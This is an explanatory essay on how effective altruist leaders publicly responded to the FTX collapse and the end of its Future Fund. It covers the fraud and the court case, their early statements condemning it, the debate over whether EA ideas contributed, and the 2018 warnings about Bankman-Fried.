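# How effective altruist leaders responded in public to the collapse of FTX and its Future Fund

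## The collapse of FTX and the people who had to respond

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. It grew out of the work of philosophers at Oxford, and by 2022 it relied heavily on two fortunes, that of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and that of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt amid reports that customers' deposits were missing, and Bankman-Fried lost his fortune. The movement's best-known figures then had to say in public what they thought of him, what they had missed, and what would happen to the work he had been funding.

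Much of that work was longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing catastrophes from AI or pandemics, is a key moral priority. Its adherents give people who will live generations from now the same weight as people alive today, and there may be a great many future people.

Bankman-Fried came into the movement through "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. The philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of EA, had argued that people who do this should take bigger risks than people who earn for themselves. He made the argument in a 2022 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which an employee of the research organisation Forethought later included in a compilation of his public remarks about Bankman-Fried. He reasoned that a second $100,000 does about as much good as the first when it is donated,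 but brings much less benefit when people spend it on themselves, so donors should look at the average result and accept a high chance of failure. His example was FTX, which Bankman-Fried had given a 20% chance of success. Forbes had since put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, and a fifth of that is $4.8 billion, far more than he could have made by staying at Jane Street, the trading firm where he started. This calculation leaves out the harm that failure does to other people, which can be very large when a business holds their deposits.

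### How the exchange failed

*U.S. v. Bankman-Fried*, by the appeals judge Barrington Parker (2026), is the fullest official account. An appeals court reads the trial evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, so the opinion gives the version the jury accepted.

FTX, founded in 2019, was a platform where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrencies, around $10–15 billion worth a day by 2022. Bankman-Fried controlled both FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm he had founded in 2017. Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, standing ready to buy and sell so that other customers could trade easily. In return, FTX gave Alameda a large line of credit and let it run a negative balance.

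Gary Wang, FTX's co-founder, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had written "special privileges" into the exchange's code, which gave Alameda a credit line of $65 billion. Some of the money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went straight into Alameda's bank account. Bankman-Fried spent customers' deposits on unrelated investments, Alameda's losses, political donations and property, while telling the public that customers' funds were safe.

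Then the cryptocurrency market fell. Alameda's net assets dropped from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to about a quarter of that by June 2022, and its lenders recalled some of their loans. Caroline Ellison, who was running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay the lenders with FTX customers' money. By October, according to Bankman-Fried himself, Alameda's balance at FTX was minus $8 billion.

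FTX collapsed in nine days. *Timeline of FTX collapse*, a page on the Timelines wiki, covers them almost hour by hour (Future Fund money had paid for other pages on the same wiki). On 2 November the news site CoinDesk reported that $5.8 billion of Alameda's $14.6 billion in assets was FTT, a token issued by FTX. On 6 November Changpeng Zhao, head of the rival exchange Binance, announced that it would sell its FTT. The next day customers began withdrawing their money in record numbers, while Bankman-Fried tweeted that FTX could cover everything it owed them. On 8 November withdrawals appeared to stop, Binance signed a non-binding agreement to buy FTX, and FTT's price fell by about 80%. Binance backed out on 9 November. On 11 November Bankman-Fried resigned and FTX filed for bankruptcy.

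### The Future Fund

The Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's longtermist grantmaking programme, lasted less than nine months. In *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), posted in late February, its team said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. The fund's areas of interest included the safe development of AI. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Ellison, Wang and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering.

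Even the lower figure was large for effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Tuna, had been the largest funder of EA projects for years, and the newsletter *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) estimated that $100 million a year would put the Future Fund at a similar level.

By the end of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues reported in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022). They divided the total like this:

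| Area | Grants and investments | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism | 61 | $34M |
| Biorisk and recovery from catastrophe | 30 | $30M |
| Artificial intelligence | 76 | $20M |
| Other | 17 | $16M |
| Empowering exceptional people | 18 | $10M |
| Epistemic institutions | 21 | $8M |
| Economic growth | 9 | $7M |
| Four smaller areas | 30 | about $7M |

AI had the most grants of any area but well under a fifth of the money. The average AI grant was about $260,000, against $1 million for biorisk, mostly because 60 of the 76 AI grants came through "regranting". Under this program, the fund gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to award as they saw fit. Staff checked each proposal mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, usually within 72 hours. About two-thirds of all regrants were below $50,000. So when the money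 stopped, a good part of the damage in AI safety probably fell on individuals and very small projects, which tend not to have reserves.

It is harder to determine how much the fund still owed when FTX failed. Its commitments had reached about $160 million by 1 September, but it was paying some grants in instalments and had not transferred all of the money. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) reports the FTX Foundation's own claim that it and related charities had donated $190 million in total. The article also reports that the news organisation ProPublica had received a third of a $5 million grant from another Bankman-Fried charity when the rest was put on hold. None of these totals includes a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic, which was an investment rather than a grant.

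### Who had to answer, and for what

Nick Beckstead, who had come from Open Philanthropy, was the Future Fund's chief executive and had the most direct responsibility for its promises. In May 2022 he told the Associated Press that about five people worked at the foundation and that it was "a bit shoestring". He and the rest of the leadership team resigned on 10 November, the day before the bankruptcy, and warned grantees that much of the promised money would probably never arrive.

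MacAskill's ties to Bankman-Fried went back furthest. They met in 2012, when Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate, attended a talk MacAskill gave at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on earning to give. By 2021 Bankman-Fried was a billionaire, and MacAskill called him that year to ask whether he still planned to donate. MacAskill also sat on the board of Effective Ventures (EV), two linked charities, one British and one American, that legally housed about a dozen EA projects. EV had no chief executive before the collapse, so its boards made the major decisions.

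Press reports described MacAskill as an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund. Bankman-Fried had offered him a six-figure salary, and he had replied that he would just give the money away. "Adviser" may slightly understate his role, since the launch announcement lists him as one of the team's four members and he was an author of the June update. He had also suggested putting Bankman-Fried in touch with Elon Musk about buying Twitter together, but no deal resulted.

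MacAskill had often praised Bankman-Fried. In a 2022 post about EA's new wealth, in Forethought's compilation, he wrote that it was "awesome, and totally the right call" that Bankman-Fried was a vegan who drove a Corolla. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he said he was "remarkably aligned with Sam" on some questions about the long-run future, but added that Bankman-Fried was more gung-ho than he was. The remark that looks worst in hindsight came in a conversation with the economist Steven Levitt, who wondered how many people go into finance to do good and then get sucked in. MacAskill called this the "corruption worry", said it did not seem to be borne out among people deeply engaged in EA, and gave Bankman-Fried as his biggest success story. He had thus vouched for Bankman-Fried's character as well as his donations, and to audiences well outside the movement, though none of this is evidence that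 he knew of any fraud.

Holden Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had no formal tie to FTX and got its money elsewhere. There were informal links, since Beckstead was a former colleague and the Future Fund's June update thanked people at Open Philanthropy for their help. But Karnofsky did not have to answer for any of Bankman-Fried's promises. People wanted to hear from him mostly because he helped run the remaining large funder.

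Rob Wiblin hosted the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation within EV, and had done a long, friendly interview with Bankman-Fried on it. He later told MacAskill about a rule of thumb from that interview, which was to read a grant proposal for one minute, ask whether another week of study would be likely to change the decision, and decide at once if not.

Max Dalton led the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences and the EA Forum, the discussion site where most of the later statements appeared. CEA was a project within EV and one of the Future Fund's largest grantees. According to a press profile of MacAskill, Bankman-Fried had served on the board of "the Centre for Effective Altruism", but EV once went by that name, so it is unclear which organization's board he served on.

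Wiblin and Dalton both worked inside a charity with MacAskill on its board, and Dalton's organisation had taken FTX money. So when their statements agree with his, they may not be independent.

### The criminal case

Prosecutors had not yet charged anyone when the first of these people spoke. Bankman-Fried was indicted in December 2022 and tried the following autumn. Ellison, Wang and Singh, the Future Fund's three other main donors, testified for the government. In November 2023, after four weeks of evidence, the jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

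On appeal, he mainly argued that FTX and Alameda had been short of cash but held enough assets to eventually repay everyone in full, and that the judge had wrongly stopped him from showing this to the jury. His claim about the assets has some support. By the summer of 2026, the bankruptcy estate had scheduled payments that would bring customers with accepted claims to 105% of what FTX owed them, as EconoTimes reported in *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). However, that percentage uses prices from the day of the bankruptcy, and some customers objected that they had missed the later rise in the value of their coins.

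The appeals court affirmed the whole judgment on 12 June 2026. Parker wrote that the fraud was complete as soon as Bankman-Fried moved customers' money to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return it. Parker relied on *Kousisis v. United States*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision under which a person can commit federal fraud without meaning to leave the victim poorer.

Kaplan refused Bankman-Fried a new trial in April 2026, and Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon in the same week as the appeal ruling, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). On 10 September he asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction* lists the two questions in his petition: whether evidence of victims' losses belongs in a prosecution of this kind, and whether so large a fine is constitutional.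 In late October the court's docket showed no date for deciding whether to hear the case, and the government's reply was due on 16 November.

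## Condemning the fraud

No court had established any of this when leading effective altruists began to speak. Karnofsky went first, on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. *Some comments on recent FTX-related events* (Karnofsky, 2022) mostly answered questions about Open Philanthropy's grants, many of which he was pausing, and turned to fraud only at the end. Less than four hours later, the Future Fund's staff announced that they had quit in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). MacAskill was one of its five signatories, so he had signed a condemnation a day before he published his own.

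Wiblin (2022) had been waiting for the Future Fund team to comment, and gave his own view in *My reaction to FTX* on 11 November. MacAskill posted a Twitter thread that night and reposted it on the EA Forum the next day as *A personal statement on FTX*. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Statement on recent events* (2022), signed by Dalton, followed on 12 November. 80,000 Hours' *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022) was online by 24 November.

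| Statement | How sure that fraud had occurred | Was the condemnation conditional? | Victims named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 10 November | Not all the facts seemed to be in | He condemned fraud in general, but not FTX | None |
| Karnofsky, edit of 13 November | "Very likely" | No | None |
| Beckstead and colleagues, 10 November (US time) | No full picture, but "fundamental questions" about the business | Yes: "to the extent that" FTX's leaders deceived people | Customers, then grantees |
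| Wiblin, 11 November | Relied on media reports | Yes, but he stated the condition only once | Depositors first, then investors, staff, collaborators and groups FTX had promised to help |
| MacAskill, 11 November | "More likely than not" | Yes, repeatedly | Customers, himself, employees, investors and Bankman-Fried's communities |
| Centre for Effective Altruism, 12 November | Gave no estimate | Yes: "if" executives lied or defrauded | Everyone affected, including customers |
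| 80,000 Hours, by 24 November | Did not know whether anything illegal had happened | Yes: any wrongdoing that "may have taken place" | Customers, employees and others who relied on FTX |

Karnofsky's edit is the only text here that condemns FTX unconditionally. Three days earlier he had said he had little idea what was going on, but now he said he was "furious" at FTX's leaders. Instead of writing more himself, he pointed readers to Twitter threads by Wiblin, Moskovitz and MacAskill, and to Evan Hubinger's post *We must be very clear*, which rejected fraud committed for the movement's sake.

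### Were the first statements equivocal?

The contrast is sharpest between Karnofsky's first text and Wiblin's. Karnofsky wrote his as questions and answers. On the allegations against FTX, he wrote that he had no special insight and had read the same tweets and news stories as everyone else. He then set FTX aside and took up the question of whether raising huge sums for good causes could justify fraud. He answered "No" and added that he disliked reasoning in which the end justifies the means.

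Wiblin opened by saying he was appalled. If the media reports were at all accurate, he wrote, at least two senior people at FTX and Alameda had done something inexcusable, and making risky trades with depositors' money without telling them was "grossly immoral". He put the depositors first because they had nothing to gain from the trades and could lose savings that their families relied on. He also answered people who said that all of crypto had been a Ponzi scheme anyway, arguing that putting money into a doubtful technology in good faith is business, whereas misappropriating that money is a crime.

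Wiblin and Karnofsky were both certain that a kind of act was wrong but unsure whether FTX had committed it. Wiblin, however, described the act that newspapers were reporting and the people it would harm, while Karnofsky's first text did not mention that any customers had lost money.

In December, a pseudonymous forum post, *I'm less approving of the EA community now*, listed Karnofsky's text under "equivocal statements". Its author thought MacAskill had minimised the event and distanced himself from a man he had known for years. Wiblin was one of the few people who had risen in the author's estimation. In the discussion below the post, the author objected that MacAskill, before condemning anyone, had offered to apologise if new information vindicated FTX. The author also took his "more likely than not" to mean about 60% confidence, which seemed far too low for someone in his position, who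 should have been following events closely.

Another participant, who disagreed with MacAskill in almost every debate within EA, defended him on this point. They argued that people must feel able to say how uncertain they are when a crowd is looking for culprits, even if the crowd has found the right one, because otherwise the group filters out evidence against its view. A third person replied that the evidence was already strong, and that they and the post's author had both been "extremely confident" of serious wrongdoing by the afternoon of 11 November.

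That last claim should be discounted somewhat, because people who describe in December how sure they were in November have the benefit of hindsight. Still, Karnofsky changed his mind by 13 November just by following the coverage, which suggests that caution about the facts was reasonable for a few days at most. MacAskill's estimate was too low, but he stated it openly and linked to the reports behind it. The charge of equivocation fits Karnofsky's first text better, but even there it is only partly right, since one of the first people to reply thanked him for stating so clearly that altruism cannot justify fraud. 80,000 Hours stayed cautious longest. It added three dated notes to its page, the last of which reported on 16 December that prosecutors had charged Bankman-Fried, but it did not change the original phrase "may have taken place".

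On 18 November, Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *My takes on the FTX situation will (mostly) be cold, not hot* that he wanted a public discussion of the warning signs and how to prevent a repeat, but did not want to rush it. He had already called the fraud very likely and unacceptable, so he was delaying only the discussion of causes and lessons.

### The argument that the perpetrators had abandoned EA

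Most of these statements did more than condemn. They also placed the conduct outside effective altruism, and MacAskill gave the fullest argument for doing so:

1. For years, EA has emphasised integrity, honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints.
2. Deceiving customers and misusing their money violates those constraints.
3. So anyone who did this "entirely abandoned the principles of the effective altruism community".

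The Centre for Effective Altruism asserted the same conclusion in two sentences, writing that the alleged activity "could not be further from our values". Karnofsky wrote more personally that the version of EA he subscribed to was about "being a good citizen, while ambitiously working toward a better world". Wiblin wrote that "no plausible ethics" lets someone lose money trading and then take other people's money to try to win it back, an objection that does not depend on what EA teaches about honesty.

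Hardly anyone disputed that fraud breaks ordinary moral rules. MacAskill wrote that he meant fraud "whether illegal or not", so his condemnation does not depend on Bankman-Fried's later legal arguments about whether customers lost anything. The claim about what EA had taught needs more checking. MacAskill provided texts to check it against, reproducing passages from his own book *What We Owe the Future* and from *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord, and linking to CEA's guiding principles and an essay by Karnofsky.

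CEA's guiding principles, which include integrity, are good evidence for MacAskill. He presented them in *Introducing CEA's Guiding Principles* (MacAskill, 2017), more than five years before the collapse. He had spent a year thinking about how the movement could avoid the problems that often bring movements down. But he noted in the same post that EA had very few ways to deal with people who represented it in harmful ways.

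*EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (Karnofsky 2022) is more awkward evidence. Karnofsky published it on 2 September, about ten weeks before FTX failed. In it, Karnofsky urges honesty and moderation, but mainly argues that EA's core ideas push the other way. Maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible plan unless you are sure you have picked the right thing, and effective altruists disagree deeply about what "good" means. Many lean towards utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall, and Karnofsky thought it unclear whether utilitarianism requires people to keep promises, or to be honest when honesty would reduce donations.

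He illustrated the danger with made-up numbers. If 80% of utilitarian effective altruists concluded that their theory supports honesty and 20% concluded that it does not, the community would still be unusually dishonest. The 20% might also change the calculation for everyone else, since integrity works best where it is common.

Karnofsky tended to agree with the objection that anyone who maximises correctly will see that being trustworthy pays off. But he doubted that anyone could make the case compelling enough to persuade nearly everybody, and a small minority can do a lot of damage. He believed that effective altruists mostly had high integrity, "more despite utilitarianism than because of it", since most of them were reasonable people with mixed values. He wrote that the core ideas "seem perilous" on their own.

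One reader, posting as Ardenlk, disagreed with Karnofsky at the time. Ardenlk thought the pressures towards moderation were stronger than those towards radicalism, since people want to be liked, live normal lives and avoid embarrassing one another. Ardenlk also argued that uncertainty about morality favours moderation and that effective altruists should treat this as part of EA's ideas. On that view, a person who commits fraud for the greater good has misunderstood EA, whereas Karnofsky's view implies that the person may have taken its central idea too literally.

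MacAskill was right that prominent effective altruists had publicly taught integrity. But one piece of evidence he cited was a warning that this teaching did not follow from EA's core ideas and depended on the good sense of the people who held those ideas.

### Did EA contribute?

Even if all of MacAskill's premises are true, EA's ideas could have helped cause a fraud that violated its principles. A movement might forbid fraud and also teach that an extra billion dollars would save a vast number of lives, which gives a follower with a failing business a motive to commit fraud. MacAskill's thread did not deny this. He wrote that he would be ashamed if goodwill that came from EA's ideas had "laundered fraud", and that he had probably been wrong to regard the misuse of those ideas as a speculative worry. But readers who saw only the words "entirely abandoned" could easily take them as a denial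 that EA's ideas played any causal role.

Within days, Moskovitz, the movement's largest remaining donor, tweeted that EA had either "encouraged Sam's unethical behavior, or provided a convenient rationalization for such actions", and that either was bad. Beaty and Gamboa quoted the tweet, and Karnofsky had recommended Moskovitz's thread alongside MacAskill's. The tweet leaves out the possibility that Bankman-Fried would have done the same thing without EA, and offers no evidence against it.

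Outside the movement, the philosopher Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, reminded longtermists that their community had directly benefited from the fraud. He left open how much the "relentless mutual backscratching" of its intellectuals had contributed to the fraud. The size of the Future Fund's grants is enough to establish that the community benefited, which is a separate question from whether it helped cause the fraud.

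Ryan Carey's version was the most detailed. He first set it out in September 2023 and repeated it in April 2024, in a comment under MacAskill's later reflections, where another reader was urging effective altruists to present themselves purely as Bankman-Fried's victims. Carey argued that EA had contributed in four ways:

- **People:** Bankman-Fried was the best-known effective altruist, most of FTX's leaders belonged to the movement, and so did most of those who ran the Future Fund.
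- **Resources:** FTX had staff and investors from EA.
- **Reputation:** Bankman-Fried's philosophy of giving and supposed frugality served as cover.
- **Ideology:** Bankman-Fried had argued about a decade earlier, on the utilitarian discussion site Felicifia, that stealing was not wrong in principle. Carey considered his professed views an extreme variant of EA.

Carey conceded that a mere victim might also have supplied people and money, and that some readers would consider the reputational help minor, so he put most weight on ideology. He also wrote that effective altruists make up about a millionth of the world's population yet had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds ever. That figure seems to rest on FTX alone, and one fraud is more than 10% of any list of fewer than ten. Carey did mention several other crypto crimes in and around the community, which would be better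 evidence if someone compared their rate with that of similar groups. His point about ideology does not depend on the statistic, but old forum posts can show only what Bankman-Fried was willing to defend in argument, not what motivated him in 2022.

A former Alameda colleague, posting as nbouscal, thought that Bankman-Fried's character flaws were not "at all a function of EA". This person had left in the 2018 dispute over how Bankman-Fried ran the firm, and was replying to questions under the Beckstead and colleagues post on 12 November 2022. Bankman-Fried reminded nbouscal of people whom friends in politics had described, because he seemed more interested in power than in doing good and may have seen doing good as a way to gain power.

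This is first-hand testimony, which neither Moskovitz nor Carey offered. However, nbouscal admitted having had one of the most negative opinions of Bankman-Fried at the company and told readers to put hardly any weight on the guess about power. Bankman-Fried was also inclined "to see the ends as justifying the means", according to nbouscal. If so, he may have brought that habit with him, but he then joined a movement where it attracted less attention than it would have elsewhere. John Maxwell, who had asked nbouscal about this, pointed to interviews in which Bankman-Fried accepted uncomfortable utilitarian conclusions. Maxwell believed effective altruists would have found such views acceptable before the collapse.

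An explanation based on Bankman-Fried's character also leaves out Ellison, Wang and Singh, who took part in the fraud too. MacAskill (2024), in *Personal reflections on FTX*, recalled that people had misgivings about Bankman-Fried but that he had heard none about the others, and that everyone described Singh as kind, thoughtful and honest. Loyalty or fear might explain what the three did as well as ideology would, but a lust for power on Bankman-Fried's part would not by itself.

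*Who's at fault for FTX's wrongdoing*, another forum post, argued that EA mattered too little to FTX to deserve blame. FTX had spent more on naming rights for one e-sports team than it had donated in total to effective altruism. The post compared effective altruists who blamed themselves to a fantasy novelist apologising for not putting enough about careful accounting into her books. This is a fair answer to people who felt personally guilty despite having no dealings with FTX. It is a weaker answer to Carey, because FTX's budget is poor evidence of what influenced its founder, and effective altruists, unlike the novelist, had encouraged Bankman-Fried to get rich in order to give.

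David Mathers, commenting on Wiblin's post on the first day, suggested that EA could also have contributed by attracting the wrong people. The people who make the most money in finance tend to be those most willing to take risks, and Mathers thought they were probably also the most likely to ignore warnings about doing wrong for good ends. A movement that encourages people to earn to give may therefore get much of its money from the members least likely to listen to its advice about integrity. Mathers did not claim that this had happened at FTX. Bankman-Fried might simply have feared public embarrassment, and traders who had never heard of utilitarianism had gambled with other people's money before.

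*My updates after FTX*, a later forum post, came to a similar view, that EA may attract some ambitious people who are reckless, deceptive or ready to break norms, and proposed acting as if they made up more than 1% of the movement. This explanation seems the most plausible of the causal claims because it fits both what nbouscal saw and the existence of the guiding principles, but it is still a conjecture drawn from very few cases.

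### How Karnofsky and MacAskill revised the argument

In a 2023 forum comment, Karnofsky wrote that he would keep most of his September essay but make the part about how effective altruists avoid the dangers of maximising "less reassuring". He also wanted someone to set out a detailed intellectual case against "hard-core utilitarianism" and was thinking about how to make that happen, though he could not promise it soon. He thought people in EA respond to arguments, so changing what they value would require someone to argue for pluralism and moderation on the merits, not just announce that they wanted a change.

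By that standard, the statements of November 2022 were inadequate. In them, EA leaders said that EA opposes "ends justify the means" reasoning and linked to earlier statements of that view. An effective altruist who suspected that a large enough sum could justify a fraud would have found little in the statements themselves to explain why it couldn't. Wiblin came closest when he remarked that doubling down on losses has blown up banks and destroyed lives many times.

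MacAskill supplied more of the missing argument in April 2024, a few weeks after Bankman-Fried's sentencing. He wrote that people had often confused EA with naive utilitarianism, which means acting on a direct calculation of total wellbeing while ignoring ordinary moral rules and the chance of error. He had stressed what was distinctive about EA, treated this confusion as other people's mistake, and answered it as "an afterthought". He now planned to present EA within "the whole of morality". This considerably qualifies his 2022 claim. Effective altruists had taught respect for common-sense rules for years, but MacAskill, their best-known advocate, had not made it central.

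He gave two reasons for keeping to those rules. First, utilitarians should take the wisdom in common-sense norms seriously and be extremely sceptical of any calculation that implies they should depart wildly from it. Second, utilitarianism is one of many plausible moral theories, so a person who is properly unsure which is true will care a great deal about consequences but still respect ordinary prohibitions.

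MacAskill also thought that effective altruists should now be stricter than other people, because outsiders trusted them less. He compared this to driving at 30 miles per hour in a 30 zone where almost everyone does 35. Another commenter, Jonas V, objected that most effective altruists had been driving at a reasonable speed, while Bankman-Fried had been doing 60 and the people who saw it had not stopped him. Jonas V concluded that effective altruists should speak out against reckless colleagues.

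MacAskill's two reasons should persuade most people who are tempted by naive utilitarianism, but they are weakest against those who most need persuading. Someone who is certain of utilitarianism will not be moved by an appeal to moral uncertainty, and someone who trusts his own calculations can decide that his case is an exception. Carey's description of Bankman-Fried as a risk-neutral utilitarian closely fits this kind of person. Karnofsky had anticipated the problem in September 2022, when he doubted that any argument for honesty would persuade enough people and instead credited the moderation of ordinary effective altruists.

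## Admitting misjudgement and explaining it late

The people who condemned Bankman-Fried in November 2022 also had to explain why they had backed him. They might have trusted him wrongly, discounted warnings about him, or known about the crime and kept quiet. None has admitted to knowing, and no inquiry has found that any of them did. Most of their admissions are about misplaced trust, which is probably the easiest of these faults to confess because the speaker is also partly a victim.

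Wiblin wrote on 11 November that he and others had been "too quick to trust". MacAskill tweeted about his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". When he wrote "I was probably wrong" in *A personal statement on FTX*, he was admitting that he had discounted a general warning, the old worry that someone might misuse EA's ideas. He did not mention any warnings about Bankman-Fried.

In 2024, MacAskill described "a crazy halo effect" around Bankman-Fried. A halo effect is the assumption that someone with one good quality, such as devotion to helping others, has other good qualities, such as honesty. Before MacAskill began advising the Future Fund, he had asked a successful crypto investor from outside EA about Bankman-Fried, and the investor replied, "He is a god." MacAskill thought he had always been too trusting, especially of anyone who seemed to be on "the EA team".

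He gave an example in an interview that month, Clearer Thinking's *What should the Effective Altruism movement learn from the SBF / FTX scandal?* (2024). In September 2022 the financial writer Michael Lewis told him that Bankman-Fried had been raising money for FTX in the Middle East. MacAskill found this odd enough to ask Singh, the FTX executive he knew best, whether anything was wrong with the company. Singh, who later pleaded guilty, said no. MacAskill's only check was to ask another person he trusted.

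Karnofsky came closer to admitting that he had discounted warnings. In a comment of 21 March 2023, he wrote that he'd had "some concerns" about Bankman-Fried and FTX but had largely thought of the situation as not his responsibility, because Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with either. He wished he had reasoned that Bankman-Fried was becoming closely identified with effective altruism, so somebody needed to work out whether this was bad and whether to distance the movement from him. He also wrote that the apparent success of people around FTX had been making him less cautious about Open Philanthropy's own funding, and that some of this was probably peer pressure.

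### The 2018 split at Alameda

The most important warnings date from early 2018, before FTX existed. Semafor was the first to report them, a week after the bankruptcy, in *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. According to its source, trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism had considered allegations of unethical business practices at Alameda and taken no action.

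TIME published a much fuller account in March 2023, *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, based on interviews with seven people and documents from the period. In April 2018, four Alameda executives met with Bankman-Fried and offered to buy him out if he resigned as chief executive. One was Tara Mac Aulay, his co-founder, who had previously run CEA. In a planning document for the meeting, they accused him of "misreporting numbers" and failing to tell investors about poor results, and wrote that "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain." He refused, so all four resigned, along with roughly half of the firm's 30 employees.

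TIME's sources said that Mac Aulay and others took their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky, and that at least three people warned MacAskill personally in 2018 and 2019. None of them claimed to have warned anyone about a specific crime or to have foreseen a fraud on this scale, and they could hardly have done so, since prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after they had left. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions, citing an investigation that EV had commissioned.

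MacAskill gave his answer thirteen months later. His argument went roughly like this:

1. He heard about the dispute only after it had happened. People who had left described Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and inclined to double down rather than accept a lower return.
2. He relied most on the investor closest to the dispute. This investor put in less money afterwards but did not pull out, so MacAskill concluded that the two sides disagreed about how to run the company, and that nobody was saying Bankman-Fried was unfit to work with.
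3. The people who left had predicted that Alameda would fail. It and FTX then became hugely successful and attracted well-known investors, so either the critics had been wrong or Bankman-Fried had matured.
4. The critics seemed to agree. In 2022, people with old grievances advised the Future Fund, took its grants, awarded grants on its behalf and traded on FTX. Some kept a large share of their wealth there.

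Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment checked a draft of this account and told him it was accurate. With permission, he quoted a private comment from one former employee, who had "conceded epistemic defeat" because Bankman-Fried had "comprehensively won" their biggest concrete disagreements.

The third step is the weakest. Alameda's success was good evidence against the prediction that it would collapse, but very little evidence about whether its founder lied to people. The fourth is better. A commenter called huw objected that it was "completely meaningless", because anyone who stayed close to FTX was staying close to its money. That is a fair point about grants and advisory posts, but it doesn't explain why former colleagues left their own savings on the exchange, which they would surely not have done if they had suspected him of taking deposits. Still, they could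 have thought their money was safe with him while believing that he misled his investors.

There is a more serious objection to the first step. An anonymous commenter pointed out that everything on MacAskill's list concerned competence, whereas TIME's sources had described warnings about honesty. The commenter asked him directly whether he had heard ethical complaints too, and he did not reply in that discussion. The two accounts differ on several points:

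| Point | TIME's sources | MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| When he first heard | Mac Aulay and others began warning EA leaders in the weeks before the April meeting | Only after the dispute |
| What he heard about Bankman-Fried | He was untrustworthy, colleagues had caught him lying, and he refused to adopt standard business practices | He was reckless and a bad manager |
| Relationships at work | People repeatedly told MacAskill about inappropriate relationships with subordinates | He heard of one relationship, in mid-2022, and nothing bad about it |
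| A tense conversation with Mac Aulay | He took Bankman-Fried's side and "basically threatened" her, according to a friend of hers | It was heated, but about a different issue as he remembers it, and she doesn't think he meant to intimidate her |

Some of this depends on memory, and Mac Aulay could probably settle the last point. But TIME reviewed emails among senior effective altruists from late 2018. In one, the writer reported raising worries about Bankman-Fried's trustworthiness directly with MacAskill, who dismissed them as "rumor". If that email is accurate, MacAskill's 2024 summary left out the most important part.

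Karnofsky also recalled hearing doubts about Bankman-Fried's honesty in 2018, though in a milder form than TIME's sources describe. Replying to TIME's report, he wrote that he did not remember Mac Aulay contacting him and had found no sign of it in his email, but was not confident that it hadn't happened. He did remember hearing that Bankman-Fried had left people "confused or misled", though it was often unclear whether Bankman-Fried had been confused himself. Karnofsky looked into this a little, felt "vaguely nervous" and spoke to some people privately, but never thought the evidence justified a public attack. He added that it would have seemed "strangely territorial" for one large funder to attack the other without very strong evidence of misconduct.

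The people who left did not all agree either. Ben West worked at Alameda for about three months in 2018 and blamed Bankman-Fried for its troubles. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, he recalled that Bankman-Fried never prepared for their meetings and played video games during them. But Bankman-Fried had also let West tell job candidates not to join, and had paid him for equity that existed only as a verbal agreement. West thought the terrible bookkeeping was the clue he could most plausibly have used, since a firm that keeps bad accounts when it is small may well do so when it is large. He preferred checks on donors that run by default, so that the movement would not depend on anyone spotting such clues.

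According to MacAskill's footnotes, Bankman-Fried was on the board of CEA US, the American charity in the group later renamed EV, when the dispute happened. MacAskill asked the investor, who still had money in Alameda, whether the charity should remove Bankman-Fried, and the investor saw no need. Bankman-Fried stepped down in 2019, when the charity began to reform its board. MacAskill therefore did wonder in 2018 whether the dispute made Bankman-Fried unfit to help govern a charity, which is a bigger question than whether he was a good manager.

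At least one warning came later. According to the New Yorker, someone wrote in a Slack channel for EA leaders in July 2022 that Bankman-Fried's reputation was very bad in some circles and might get "much, much worse". MacAskill told the magazine that he did not recall seeing the message.

### What forecasters expected

All these warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight. Forecasts people wrote at the time are a better guide to what a careful observer could have believed, and two came up in the discussion of MacAskill's post.

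Jonas V, the commenter who had compared Bankman-Fried to a man driving at 60, put the yearly risk that FTX's customers would lose money at 10% in November 2021 and 5% in March 2022. He lowered it because FTX had survived a crash in crypto prices, passed an audit and attracted the investment firm Sequoia. In March 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus, who earn points for accuracy, put the chance of any default on customers' funds that year at 1.3%.

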